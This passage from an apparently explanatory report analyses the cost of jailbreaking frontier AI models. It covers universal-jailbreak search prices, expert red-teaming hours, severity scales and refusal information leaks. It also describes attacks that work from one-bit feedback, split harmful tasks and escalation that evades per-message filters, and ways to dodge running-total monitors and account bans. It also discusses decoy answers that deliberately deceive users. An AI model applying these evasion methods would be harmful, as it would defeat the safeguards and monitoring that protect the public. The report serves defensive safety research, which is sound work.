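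To save money, the team tested the combinations in rounds. There were five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination first faced eight harmful requests in a domain, and stayed in the test if the model gave usable help with at least four. It then had to succeed on half of 24 new requests. The survivors faced all 72 requests in the domain, and the team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. Timm and colleagues reported these results:

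| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The prices for Grok and Gemini are search costs of the form c/p. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations worked, or about one in 16, so $58 corresponds to a little under $4 for each combination tried. On Gemini 3.1 Pro about one in 56 worked, at roughly $5 each. (The match is only approximate, because the team also corrected for combinations that largely duplicate each other.)

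The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. No combination worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was no success rate to put into the formula. But 1,000 failures do not prove that p is zero. If 0.3% of combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05. The bound is based on how common working combinations could be without turning up in the sample, so a longer test that also found nothing would have raised it without any change in the model. The real cost by this method could be $15,000 or $1 million, or there may be no working combination to find.

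According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, these figures measure how hard an attack is to find for somebody who already has FAR.AI's tools. Anyone else would first have to collect the techniques, write the software that combines them, and find a way to score thousands of answers, and the estimate excludes these set-up costs. The figures are therefore not market prices, which would also depend on how many buyers shared the search cost and how soon the developer was likely to patch the vulnerability.

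An experienced attacker would also pay much less than the random search suggests. The expert's combinations worked 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If they cost as much to test as the random ones, the fees for finding a universal jailbreak would be about $5 on Grok and $11 on Gemini. The true fees would be somewhat higher because promising combinations go through more rounds, and the attacker would also have to cover the expert's time. Even so, a few hours of an expert's time could replace most of the spending on random search. Expertise made no difference on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where all 500 expert combinations failed.

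The expert did best in the same domains as the random search. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.93. Developers can therefore run a cheap random test to find where a safeguard is weakest, without hiring an expert.

An attacker gets less for $58 than the announcement suggests. The announcement describes an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report's definition requires a jailbreak to be universal in only one, and most of those from the random search were universal in just one. The cheapest domain to break was cyber on Grok 4.5, at $24. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, although the expert's combinations had produced ten on the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

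The larger omission is adaptive attacks. Every combination was fixed in advance, so the program never changed an attack in response to a refusal. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a write-up of a podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, this was deliberate, and Gleave does not regard the test as the hardest possible. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out partly because running them on so many combinations would have been too expensive. They also note that such attacks can work particularly well on the most robust models, where fixed ones tend to stall. Nasr and colleagues likewise found that adaptive attacks broke defences that had looked nearly perfect. The $14,000 is therefore a lower bound for one method of attack, and a patient attacker might well find a cheaper method.

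The counts for the weaker models are probably too low as well. People on the FAR.AI team marked 600 of the answers by hand and found that the automatic scoring had missed 24% of the real successes but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. Neither the software nor the people checked whether the harmful answers were correct. For strong models this matters less than it might seem, because Zhu and colleagues measured only small losses of accuracy.

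Each price also applies to only one way of accessing a model. FAR.AI sent its requests through the companies' APIs, as plain conversations, without giving the model tools or a long task. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that developers may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers and on different platforms. It recommends that they report how easily attackers can get past the safeguards for each major configuration instead of once per model. On that view, the $278 figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro should be reported as the price through the API in July.

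### Expert time

For the best-defended models, skilled labour is likely to cost more than API fees. AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In its best-known comparison, they needed ten minutes for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later, a roughly 40-fold increase. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended areas. AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer than seven hours.

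The testers broke the earlier system with a public attack, but no such attack was available for the later one. The 40-fold figure is therefore a better measure of what an attacker would have faced than of how much harder it had become to search for an attack. At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, the expert's bill rises from $25 to over $1,000.

The increase did not apply everywhere. On the same model, the experts needed much less time for requests outside biology, and some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably better protected either. AISI used data from a public contest to compare models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into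 their defences. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models held up against attacks, had been improving layered safeguards in their products for about a year or more.

Testers spent far more hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, safeguard classifiers trained on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 183 outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but this version also refused far too many harmless questions to be usable. In February 2025 the company opened a more practical version to the public, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with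 a universal jailbreak.

These results do not necessarily conflict with AISI's seven hours. The 3,000 hours were split among 183 people, which is only about 16 hours each, and much of that time was presumably spent learning the same lessons separately. The total does not show that one very good tester would fail after 100 hours. The tests also set different tasks on different systems, and AISI does not name the model that took seven hours. Hours of unsuccessful testing are a little like FAR.AI's lower bound, since they measure how much effort failed but not how much would have been enough, though they depend more on who the testers were.

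AISI's comparison covers models released up to October 2025, so it is old for this field. Timm and colleagues write that in recent tests by their team and others, the most robust models' current safeguards were much stronger than earlier ones, though still imperfect. They do not give the improvement in hours.

### The chance that one attempt works

More recent figures exist for p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, includes benchmarks of how well 54 models withstand jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. Some of the attacks are single messages and others are longer conversations. The results for three models released in November are:

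| Model | Chemical: chance of a break in one attempt | Biological: chance of a break in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average to get one harmful chemical answer from GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 18 from Gemini 4 Neon. Both numbers are surprisingly small for two of the strongest models on the market. They are only rough estimates, because an average success rate hides the difference between easy and hard requests.

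Gray Swan's results do not contradict FAR.AI's failure to find any universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan counts individual breaks, while FAR.AI looked for a single method that works on three quarters of the requests in a domain. A model can occasionally give a harmful answer without having a general weakness of that kind. The success rate per attempt is the better measure for an attacker with one question, but someone who needs dozens of answers for a long project would care more about the price of a universal jailbreak.

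Gray Swan also runs public contests, which supply attacks for its benchmarks. In the latest, from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to models whose names they did not know. They achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% (about 330 messages per break), and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4% (about nine messages per break).

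Success varied widely among contestants, and only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke anything. The average contestant sent more than 1,200 messages. If every message had had a 2.8% chance of working, almost nobody who sent that many would have failed, though some of those who failed probably gave up after a few messages. The successful quarter averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that many found a working method and reused it on other requests or models. If so, the 2.8% combines low odds during the search with much better odds afterwards. An estimate based on it would understate how many attempts a newcomer needs and overstate how many a contestant with a working method needs.

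A rate per attempt also leaves out what an attacker spends or risks on each attempt. Contestants compete for prizes on Gray Swan's own platform and have no reason to fear a ban for a failed message. Needing 71 attempts is a serious obstacle for an attacker whose account closes after three flags, but an attacker who can keep sending messages at a few cents each can make that many in an afternoon.

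### How bad is the jailbreak?

All of these measures count every successful jailbreak equally. A method that gets a model to explain a well-known software flaw counts the same as one that gets it to find flaws nobody else can. In June 2026, a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to a dispute when developers and governments had no common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July, in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, that Anthropic published a draft scale when it made the model available again worldwide. The company had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block more borderline requests than earlier models' classifiers did, so they also refused more harmless requests.

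The draft from Anthropic covers only cyberattacks. It rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores on four questions:

- *Capability gain.* How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? The top score is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up an expert.
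- *Breadth.* On how many different targets and tasks does the same technique work?
- *Ease of weaponisation.* How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- *Discoverability.* How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

Most of these correspond to parts of the cost formula. Discoverability largely reflects the search cost, ease of weaponisation is close to the reuse cost, and breadth affects how many uses the attacker gets from one search. Capability gain is new, because it concerns what the attacker gets for the money. If capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0, however cheap and general the jailbreak is. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance if no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it.

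Capability gain depends on what other models and tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have received a serious rating, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak with the same result today gets CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. A severity rating can therefore go out of date as other models and tools catch up, even if nobody repairs the jailbreak.

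Adding up the scores can understate the danger of a secret jailbreak. A technique that took specialists months to develop and remains secret scores zero for discoverability, which lowers its total. The lower total makes sense if a researcher found the technique and reported it in confidence. But if a hostile state found it, that state can already use it, and the secrecy only makes the developer less likely to notice. Reviewers could raise the rating then, but only if they knew about the jailbreak.

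In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed its own scheme for grading jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have long used to rate software flaws and decide which to fix first. The scheme's three criteria are the capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and its ease of use. These closely resemble the first three questions in Anthropic's draft.

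Any such scale depends on people reporting what they find. Anthropic invited reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that handles security reports for companies. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argued that researchers across the field still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. They added that companies can usually repair a jailbreak once they learn of it.

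## Can a refusal be made to tell an attacker nothing?

Every refusal reveals at least that an attempt failed, and most reveal more. In the cost formula, this extra information lets p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, rise from one attempt to the next. A developer who withholds the information can make the attacker's search longer without making the classifiers better at recognising harm.

### What a response gives away

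A refusal leaks information most plainly when it gives a reason. If it mentions nerve agents, the attacker learns which part of the request triggered it. Partial answers leak information too. Many services send text to the user while the model is still writing, so when a classifier stops a reply partway, the attacker keeps the text already sent and can see roughly where the classifier intervened.

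Numbers are more useful to an attacker than words because they are easier to compare. Some services let customers see the probabilities a language model gives to possible next tokens, which show how close the model came to agreeing. Other services return a classifier's ratings. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers using current Gemini models, describes responses that come with ratings for the probability and severity of each category of harm. A model that displays its reasoning may also reveal why it refused.

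The timing of a refusal can show which safeguard acted. An input classifier can block a request before the model writes anything, while an output classifier needs some text to check, so a very quick refusal suggests that the input classifier acted. Cryptographers have dealt with such leaks for decades. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on securing AI agents for business use, notes that timing differences of less than a millisecond can expose secret encryption keys. It also warns that if an error message appears only when some hidden fact is true, each run of the program leaks up to one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

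Developers have good reasons to reveal some of this, since vague refusals leave honest users guessing. According to Anthropic's API guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a blocked reply came with no refusal message in September 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic was returning a policy category and an explanation. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists codes that show which type of filter blocked a reply, though the service deletes the reply's text.

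### Warmer and colder

Researchers often say that a detailed refusal gives the attacker a "gradient signal". In the strict sense, a gradient is a list of derivatives. For an image classifier, it states how fast the classifier's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Anyone who has the model's parameters can calculate the gradient exactly and see which way to change every pixel. Customers of a hosted model can't, but if the service reveals scores they can estimate it. For a single number x and a small step h, the derivative of a score f is roughly

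(f(x + h) − f(x − h))/2h

so two queries are enough to estimate one derivative. In the loose sense, a gradient signal is any hint that the latest attempt was warmer or colder than the one before.

Such hints made the password in the earlier example far easier to guess, and a simple lock shows how much each hint can reveal. The lock has 20 switches, each up or down, and opens only when all 20 are right. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 settings, so someone who learns only whether the lock opened needs about 524,000 tries on average. If a display also shows how many switches are right, that number rises or falls when one switch is flipped, which shows the correct position for that switch. The lock can then be opened within 21 tries.

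Each flip on the second lock answers one yes-or-no question. Both answers are equally likely, so each flip gives the attacker a full bit, and 20 bits identify the setting. On the first lock the answer is almost certain to be no, so the attacker learns almost nothing from it, about 0.00002 bits on the first try. A classifier that blocks every attempt, good or bad, and reveals nothing else leaves the attacker in much the same position as the first lock does.

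### How much a signal is worth

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put a price on these signals. They treat an attack as an effort to learn a hidden fact, and let I be the number of bits about it that each response leaks. An attacker who accepts a probability ε of failing then needs about

N = log₂(1/ε)/I

queries. For a 1% chance of failure, log₂(100) is about 6.6 bits. If each response leaks half a bit, the attacker needs about 13 queries, and if it leaks 0.005 bits, about 1,330.

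The formula works better as a rule of thumb than as the strict minimum that Kaneko and Baldwin present. A response that settled a yes-or-no fact with certainty would leak one bit and end the search after one query, but the formula gives a minimum of almost seven. Their measurements are more persuasive. They attacked seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to jailbreak them, extract their hidden instructions, and recover text they had been trained to forget. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen.

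For attackers who adjusted each query to the last response, doubling the estimated information leaked by each response roughly halved the number of queries they needed. Attackers who kept rewording the request gained almost nothing from the extra information. Withholding it therefore greatly slows attackers who adapt, but has little effect on the others. The exact numbers probably don't carry over to today's best-defended products, because Kaneko and Baldwin tested older or smaller models and counted a jailbreak as successful whenever a moderation filter flagged the reply as harmful.

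### Taking the signal away

Each countermeasure closes some of these leaks and leaves others open:

| Countermeasure | What it hides | What the attacker can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding scores and token probabilities | How close an attempt came | Whether it failed, and any stated reason |
| Checking the whole reply before sending it | Partial answers | Whether the attempt failed |
| One fixed refusal message | The reason and the safeguard that acted | Whether the attempt failed, and how quickly |
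| Uniform timing | Which safeguard acted, and when | Whether the attempt failed |
| Randomised verdicts | Whether a small change made a difference | The same thing, after enough repeats |
| Decoy answers | Whether the attempt failed | Whatever a check of the answer reveals |

Even a plain refusal helps an attacker who keeps track of what failed. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, looked at 100 successful runs of an automated attack against an input filter. The filter stopped 88 of them at the first step, but 36 had succeeded by the third step, 80 by the fourth and all 100 by the fifth. The last figure means little because the sample contained only successful runs. If the chance of success had been the same at every step, the first step would have had the most successes. Instead, 44 runs succeeded at the fourth, so the attack seems to have improved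 as it went along.

Uniform timing means delaying fast replies so that they take as long as slow ones. *Mirage* (2026) applies this to a related leak. To save computing power, some services reuse their work on text that several prompts share, so a fast reply can reveal what another customer recently sent. *Mirage* lets the service keep reusing its work but delays the reply as if the work had been done again. A developer could similarly delay early refusals to make all refusals look alike, without slowing real answers.

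Randomness can help or hurt the defender. Kaneko and Baldwin found that models leaked more when their wording was more random, so making answers more predictable raised the number of queries an attacker needed. Randomness in the classifier's verdict, however, makes it harder for the attacker to compare two attempts. Suppose a classifier blocks one prompt 90% of the time and a slightly better one 80% of the time. The attacker would have to send each about 100 times to be reasonably sure which is better. Learning therefore takes far more queries, but even the first prompt gets through one time in ten by luck.

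### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers have already tried hiding the gradient to protect image classifiers. Small changes to a picture, often too slight for people to notice, can make a classifier mistake it for something else, and many early defences seemed to prevent this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine such defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the classifier's mistakes. The derivatives were missing or wrong in some defences, depended on random choices in others, and were too large or too small to use in others. Athalye and colleagues developed ways round all three kinds.

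Masking is also hard to rule out. Other researchers began testing for it with a list of five warning signs, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the signs miss some cases. It focuses especially on defences that add random noise, which often appear strong because of masking.

Hiding scores made attacks more expensive, at least for a time. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked a standard image classifier as an outside customer would. A successful attack took a median of 11,550 queries when all the scores were visible, 49,624 when only the top label and its score were visible, and 2.7 million with labels alone. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that one commercial image filter then charged, hiding the scores would have raised the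 bill from about $28 to almost $6,500. The attack still worked on 90% of the images with labels alone, compared with 99% when all the scores were visible.

Attackers soon needed fewer queries. Before the end of the same year, *Guessing Smart* (2018) reported an attack that used only labels and needed fewer than 15,000 queries. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2020) then reported an attack that needed 10 to 20 times fewer queries than the best earlier methods they tested. The experiments differed, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but most of the protection from hiding scores disappeared within about two years.

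Testers can make the same mistake with language models. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) point out that jailbreak methods differ greatly in the computing effort they need, and compare them under a common standard in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, first released as *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. If testers have only enough computing power for a few tries of a demanding attack, a model may look secure only because it is hard to test, and it will stop looking secure once somebody finds an attack that needs less computing.

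### One bit was enough

In February 2026 AISI published the clearest test so far of whether withholding information from attackers can protect a language model. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack whose only feedback from each query is whether the classifier flagged it, with no scores, reasons or token probabilities. The attack found universal jailbreaks for the Constitutional Classifiers that guarded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier that guarded OpenAI's GPT-5, two of the strongest defences then in use.

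| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Query fees | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score on unseen harmful biology questions | 25.5%, or 68% with some extra prompting | 75.6% |
| Average of the best scores in 50 tries | 39.9%, or 80.4% with extra prompting | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details the answers contained, and both systems scored 0% without the attack. In the full paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) explain that the averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so a typical query scored lower than the averages. The testers also needed a separate jailbreak, found by hand, to get past the models' own refusals, which they describe as the much easier part.

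Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded against its classifiers from the outside. OpenAI confirmed the same for its input classifier, excluding attacks that started from human-written examples. Hiding everything except the verdict had apparently helped to keep automated attacks out, since most earlier methods depend on more detailed feedback. That protection ended when someone designed a method that needs only the verdict.

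The attack would cost an outsider far more than the query fees. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. At the illustrative rate of $150 an hour, three months of one person's full-time work comes to about $78,000, more than 200 times the larger of the two query bills. Nearly all of that is part of the set-up cost F in the cost formula. If somebody released working software, F would fall to almost nothing for everyone else, so AISI has withheld the code and some of the details.

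The attack also produced many flags. AISI ran it on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and ordinary accounts would probably have been closed. If the classifier had flagged only one query in ten, the 660,000 queries would have produced 66,000 flags. With a limit of three flags per account, the attacker would have used up 22,000 accounts. At an invented price of $1 each, the accounts would have cost far more than the queries. AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring over trying to perfect the classifier's judgement of each message.

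A better classifier still increased the number of queries the attack needed. The same attack took only 25,000 to 30,000 queries against a simple classifier, which the team built by giving a small model written instructions. It took more than 20 times as many against the two commercial systems, even though each query revealed at least as much. According to Davies and colleagues, Anthropic found in early tests that switching at random between two similar classifiers might make a system harder to attack, even though each was vulnerable alone. AISI has not tested the attack against highly random classifiers.

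Refusing without explanation therefore lengthens an attacker's search but doesn't end it, and how much that helps the defender depends on what each query costs. At about a twentieth of a cent per query, even 660,000 queries were cheap. The same search would be very expensive if every flag brought the attacker closer to losing an account.

### Answers that only look like success

An attacker can learn even from a silent system, because a blocked attempt looks different from a successful one. Decoy answers are meant to remove that difference. The idea comes from network security, where defenders set up honeypots, fake computers that attract intruders and waste their time. Machine learning researchers have adapted it for several purposes. *Let Them Steal* (2026), for example, uses decoys to mislead people who try to copy a model by asking it many questions.

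Zhao and colleagues built ProAct, a decoy system against jailbreaks that acts only when the model has refused a request. A second model receives a short summary of the topic, not the request itself, and writes a harmless reply that looks like forbidden help. A third model judges whether the reply is convincing and sends it back for revision if it isn't. An attack program that mistakes the decoy for a success stops searching.

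The team tested ProAct with six models, four attack programs and four sets of harmful requests. In the best case, the attack success rate fell from 94% to zero. The rate ended below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations, but in 18 of those it had started below 5%. ProAct was much less effective against the strongest program, which still succeeded against one model on 80% of the requests in one set, down from 95%. Adding ProAct to a filter on the model's outputs cut that program's success rate from 8–26% to 2% or less, but another program still succeeded on 30% to 41% of requests.

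These programs were unusually easy to deceive because each stopped at the first apparent success. In the main tests, ProAct refined its decoys against GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that the attack programs used to judge their results. A stronger judge, GPT-5, was almost as easy to fool in a smaller test, giving the decoys an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance. Many decoys were strings of symbols or code that supposedly contained hidden instructions. A person who tried to decode one would soon find nothing there and could carry on with the attack.

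*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses decoys to keep an attacker talking. One component delays its replies and keeps them vague, another offers misleading hints of progress, a third records the attacker's behaviour, and a fourth coordinates the rest. In 100 attack conversations of 3 to 10 turns, the average attack success rate ranged from 6% to 14% across four older models, compared with 11% to 26% for the best alternative defence on each. Other models rated the replies as misleading in 53% to 67% of cases, but nobody tested whether human attackers believed them. Each interaction took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, which would barely slow an attacker whose program can run many conversations at once.

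Decoys could still make an attack much more expensive if they were hard to recognise. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and one failure in ten gets a decoy. The attacker receives about 100 decoys for every real answer. If an expert at $150 an hour needs an hour to expose each one, the decoys add $15,000 to the search. But if a cheap automatic check catches 97% of them, only about three are left, and the extra cost falls to $450.

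A check that good may be realistic. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one AI attacker recognised common network honeypots 97% of the time when it had a list of clues to look for, but only 19% of the time without the list. Honeypots are fake computers, and no comparable figure exists for fake answers. Still, the result suggests that decoys work best when attackers don't expect them, so their value would probably fall once a developer used them widely.

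### Is it acceptable to deceive users?

A decoy is a lie, and some honest users will receive it. If a model wrongly refuses a toxicology student's question, the student at least knows to look elsewhere. A student who gets a convincing fake answer may believe it, and false information about poisons can hurt someone. Users who knew that the model sometimes invented answers on purpose would also have reason to doubt its genuine ones.

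Zhao and colleagues reply that their decoys replace only refusals, so nobody loses a useful answer. They also found that scores on a standard test of following instructions did not change. But that test consists of ordinary tasks, which a model has little reason to refuse, so it doesn't measure the effect on people like the student. *HoneyTrap* has a similar gap, because its 100 harmless conversations came mostly from a general benchmark of tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding, not from the borderline questions most likely to set off the defence.

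*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes a decoy that involves much less deception. A specially trained model adds vague remarks and follow-up questions that contain nothing anyone could act on. An honest user can treat them as requests for clarification, while an attacker may take them as a sign of weakness and reveal more. The paper reports no large-scale measurements, so nobody knows how often attackers would respond this way.

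A developer could also reserve decoys for accounts that are almost certainly hostile. Network honeypots similarly raise few ethical worries because ordinary users have no reason to visit them. But attackers and honest users reach a chatbot through the same interface, so the developer would first have to tell them apart, which is seldom possible from a single message.

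## Can a defender notice an attack that builds up slowly?

A series of messages may show whether its sender is an attacker, though a single message seldom does. Developers can therefore look for attacks in the history of a conversation, an account or the whole service. This can make attacks more difficult even if the filters for single messages stay the same, because an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to work more slowly or spread the work over more accounts.

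### Escalation and split tasks

Escalation happens within one conversation. A request that the model would have refused at the start looks like a small step by the time the user makes it.

In a split task, or decomposition attack, the attacker divides a harmful job into requests that honest people also make, then combines the answers elsewhere. The requests may arrive in one conversation, in several, or through accounts that seem to belong to different people. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) is a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, models that carry out work with software tools. Each task is split into three to nine pieces, six on average. To check that the pieces looked harmless, the team showed each piece to three filter models without the rest of the task.

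A safeguard that checks each message separately can miss a gradual escalation because every step may stay below its limit. It also misses harmful tasks split into separate requests, because most people who send any one of those requests mean no harm. Blocking the request would stop them too, so a better filter for single messages would not fix this.

Researchers at the technology company Cisco compared single messages with longer conversations. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and also made 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt. The attack success rates for seven of the models were:

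| Model | Single message | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Five of the 15 models did worse in conversations than against single messages, by more than 15 percentage points. Amazon's three Nova models did better in conversations, by at least 26 points. The success rate of single-message attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist attacks in a longer conversation.

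The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of escalation, because the two tests used different prompts and Cisco deliberately included difficult ones among the single messages. Gradual escalation succeeded least often of the five conversational strategies, at 20%, and role-play succeeded most often, at 30%. Cisco also tested the models without the filters and monitoring that a finished product may have.

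Split tasks can get more out of a well-guarded model than jailbreaks do. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assembled 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak open-weight models usually got wrong and that well-guarded models usually refused. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly. The best of the jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. (A guesser would also have got some right.)

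The pieces of split questions were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. The team measured detection by AUC, the chance that a filter gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard filter, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

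Split tasks fit the cost formula differently from jailbreaks. GPT-5 answered 48% of the pieces, so p was high and the search cost almost nothing. Most of the attacker's cost comes from dividing the task and combining the answers. To raise that cost, a developer has to make the requests expensive to send together.

### Keeping a running total

One way to detect escalation is to add up weak signs of trouble. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. Let x(t) be the score, from 0 to 1, that a safeguard gives to message t, with higher scores for more suspicious messages. The running total S starts at 0, and after each message it becomes

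S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

where k is an allowance for the suspicion that ordinary messages attract. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h.

Suppose that k = 0.2 and h = 0.9, and that a user's messages become steadily more suspicious:

| Message | Score x | x − k | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
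| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A filter that blocks any single message scoring above 0.7 would let all six through, but the running total passes 0.9 at the sixth message and sets off the alarm.

The total never falls below zero, so an attacker can't use harmless messages to offset later suspicious ones. Without that rule, 100 messages scoring 0.1 would bring the total to −10, and the attacker could then send 27 messages scoring 0.6 without setting off the alarm. With the rule, the third message scoring 0.6 sets off the alarm.

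The further the scores are above k, the sooner the alarm goes off. If every message scores 0.5, the total grows by 0.3 each time and the alarm goes off at the fourth message. If every message scores 0.25, it goes off at the nineteenth, and at 0.2 or below it never goes off. Lowering k or h catches more of the patient attackers but also flags more honest users whose work sounds suspicious.

An attacker can avoid triggering the alarm by sending harmless messages between the attack messages, but this takes longer. Suppose an attack needs 100 messages that score 0.6, and harmless messages score 0.1. Each attack message adds 0.4 to the total and each harmless one subtracts 0.1, so once the total is near the limit, the attacker needs four harmless messages for every further attack message. The whole attack takes 491 messages instead of 100. At one message a minute, that is more than eight hours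 instead of an hour and 40 minutes. The extra fees are small at a few cents per message, and a program can send the messages unattended.

The attacker can avoid even this delay if the total resets to zero with each new conversation. Two messages that each score 0.6 bring the total to only 0.8, so the attacker could send the same 100 messages in 50 short conversations. A running total therefore does little to slow a determined attacker unless the developer keeps one total for the whole account.

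### Does adding up the scores work?

The detector in *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates a risk score from the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter model and uses a cumulative sum to detect escalation. Across three collections of attack conversations, it flagged attacks an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before they succeeded. Five filters that judged each turn separately flagged them after they had succeeded.

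Most of this early warning came from a component that simulates how the conversation might continue. The cumulative sum mainly reduced false alarms. When Yan and colleagues removed it, the detector caught more attacks (93.8% instead of 88.7%) and caught them earlier, but the false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. Harmless conversations contain odd moments, and with the cumulative sum, the detector doesn't flag a conversation for an odd moment if the next few messages are ordinary.

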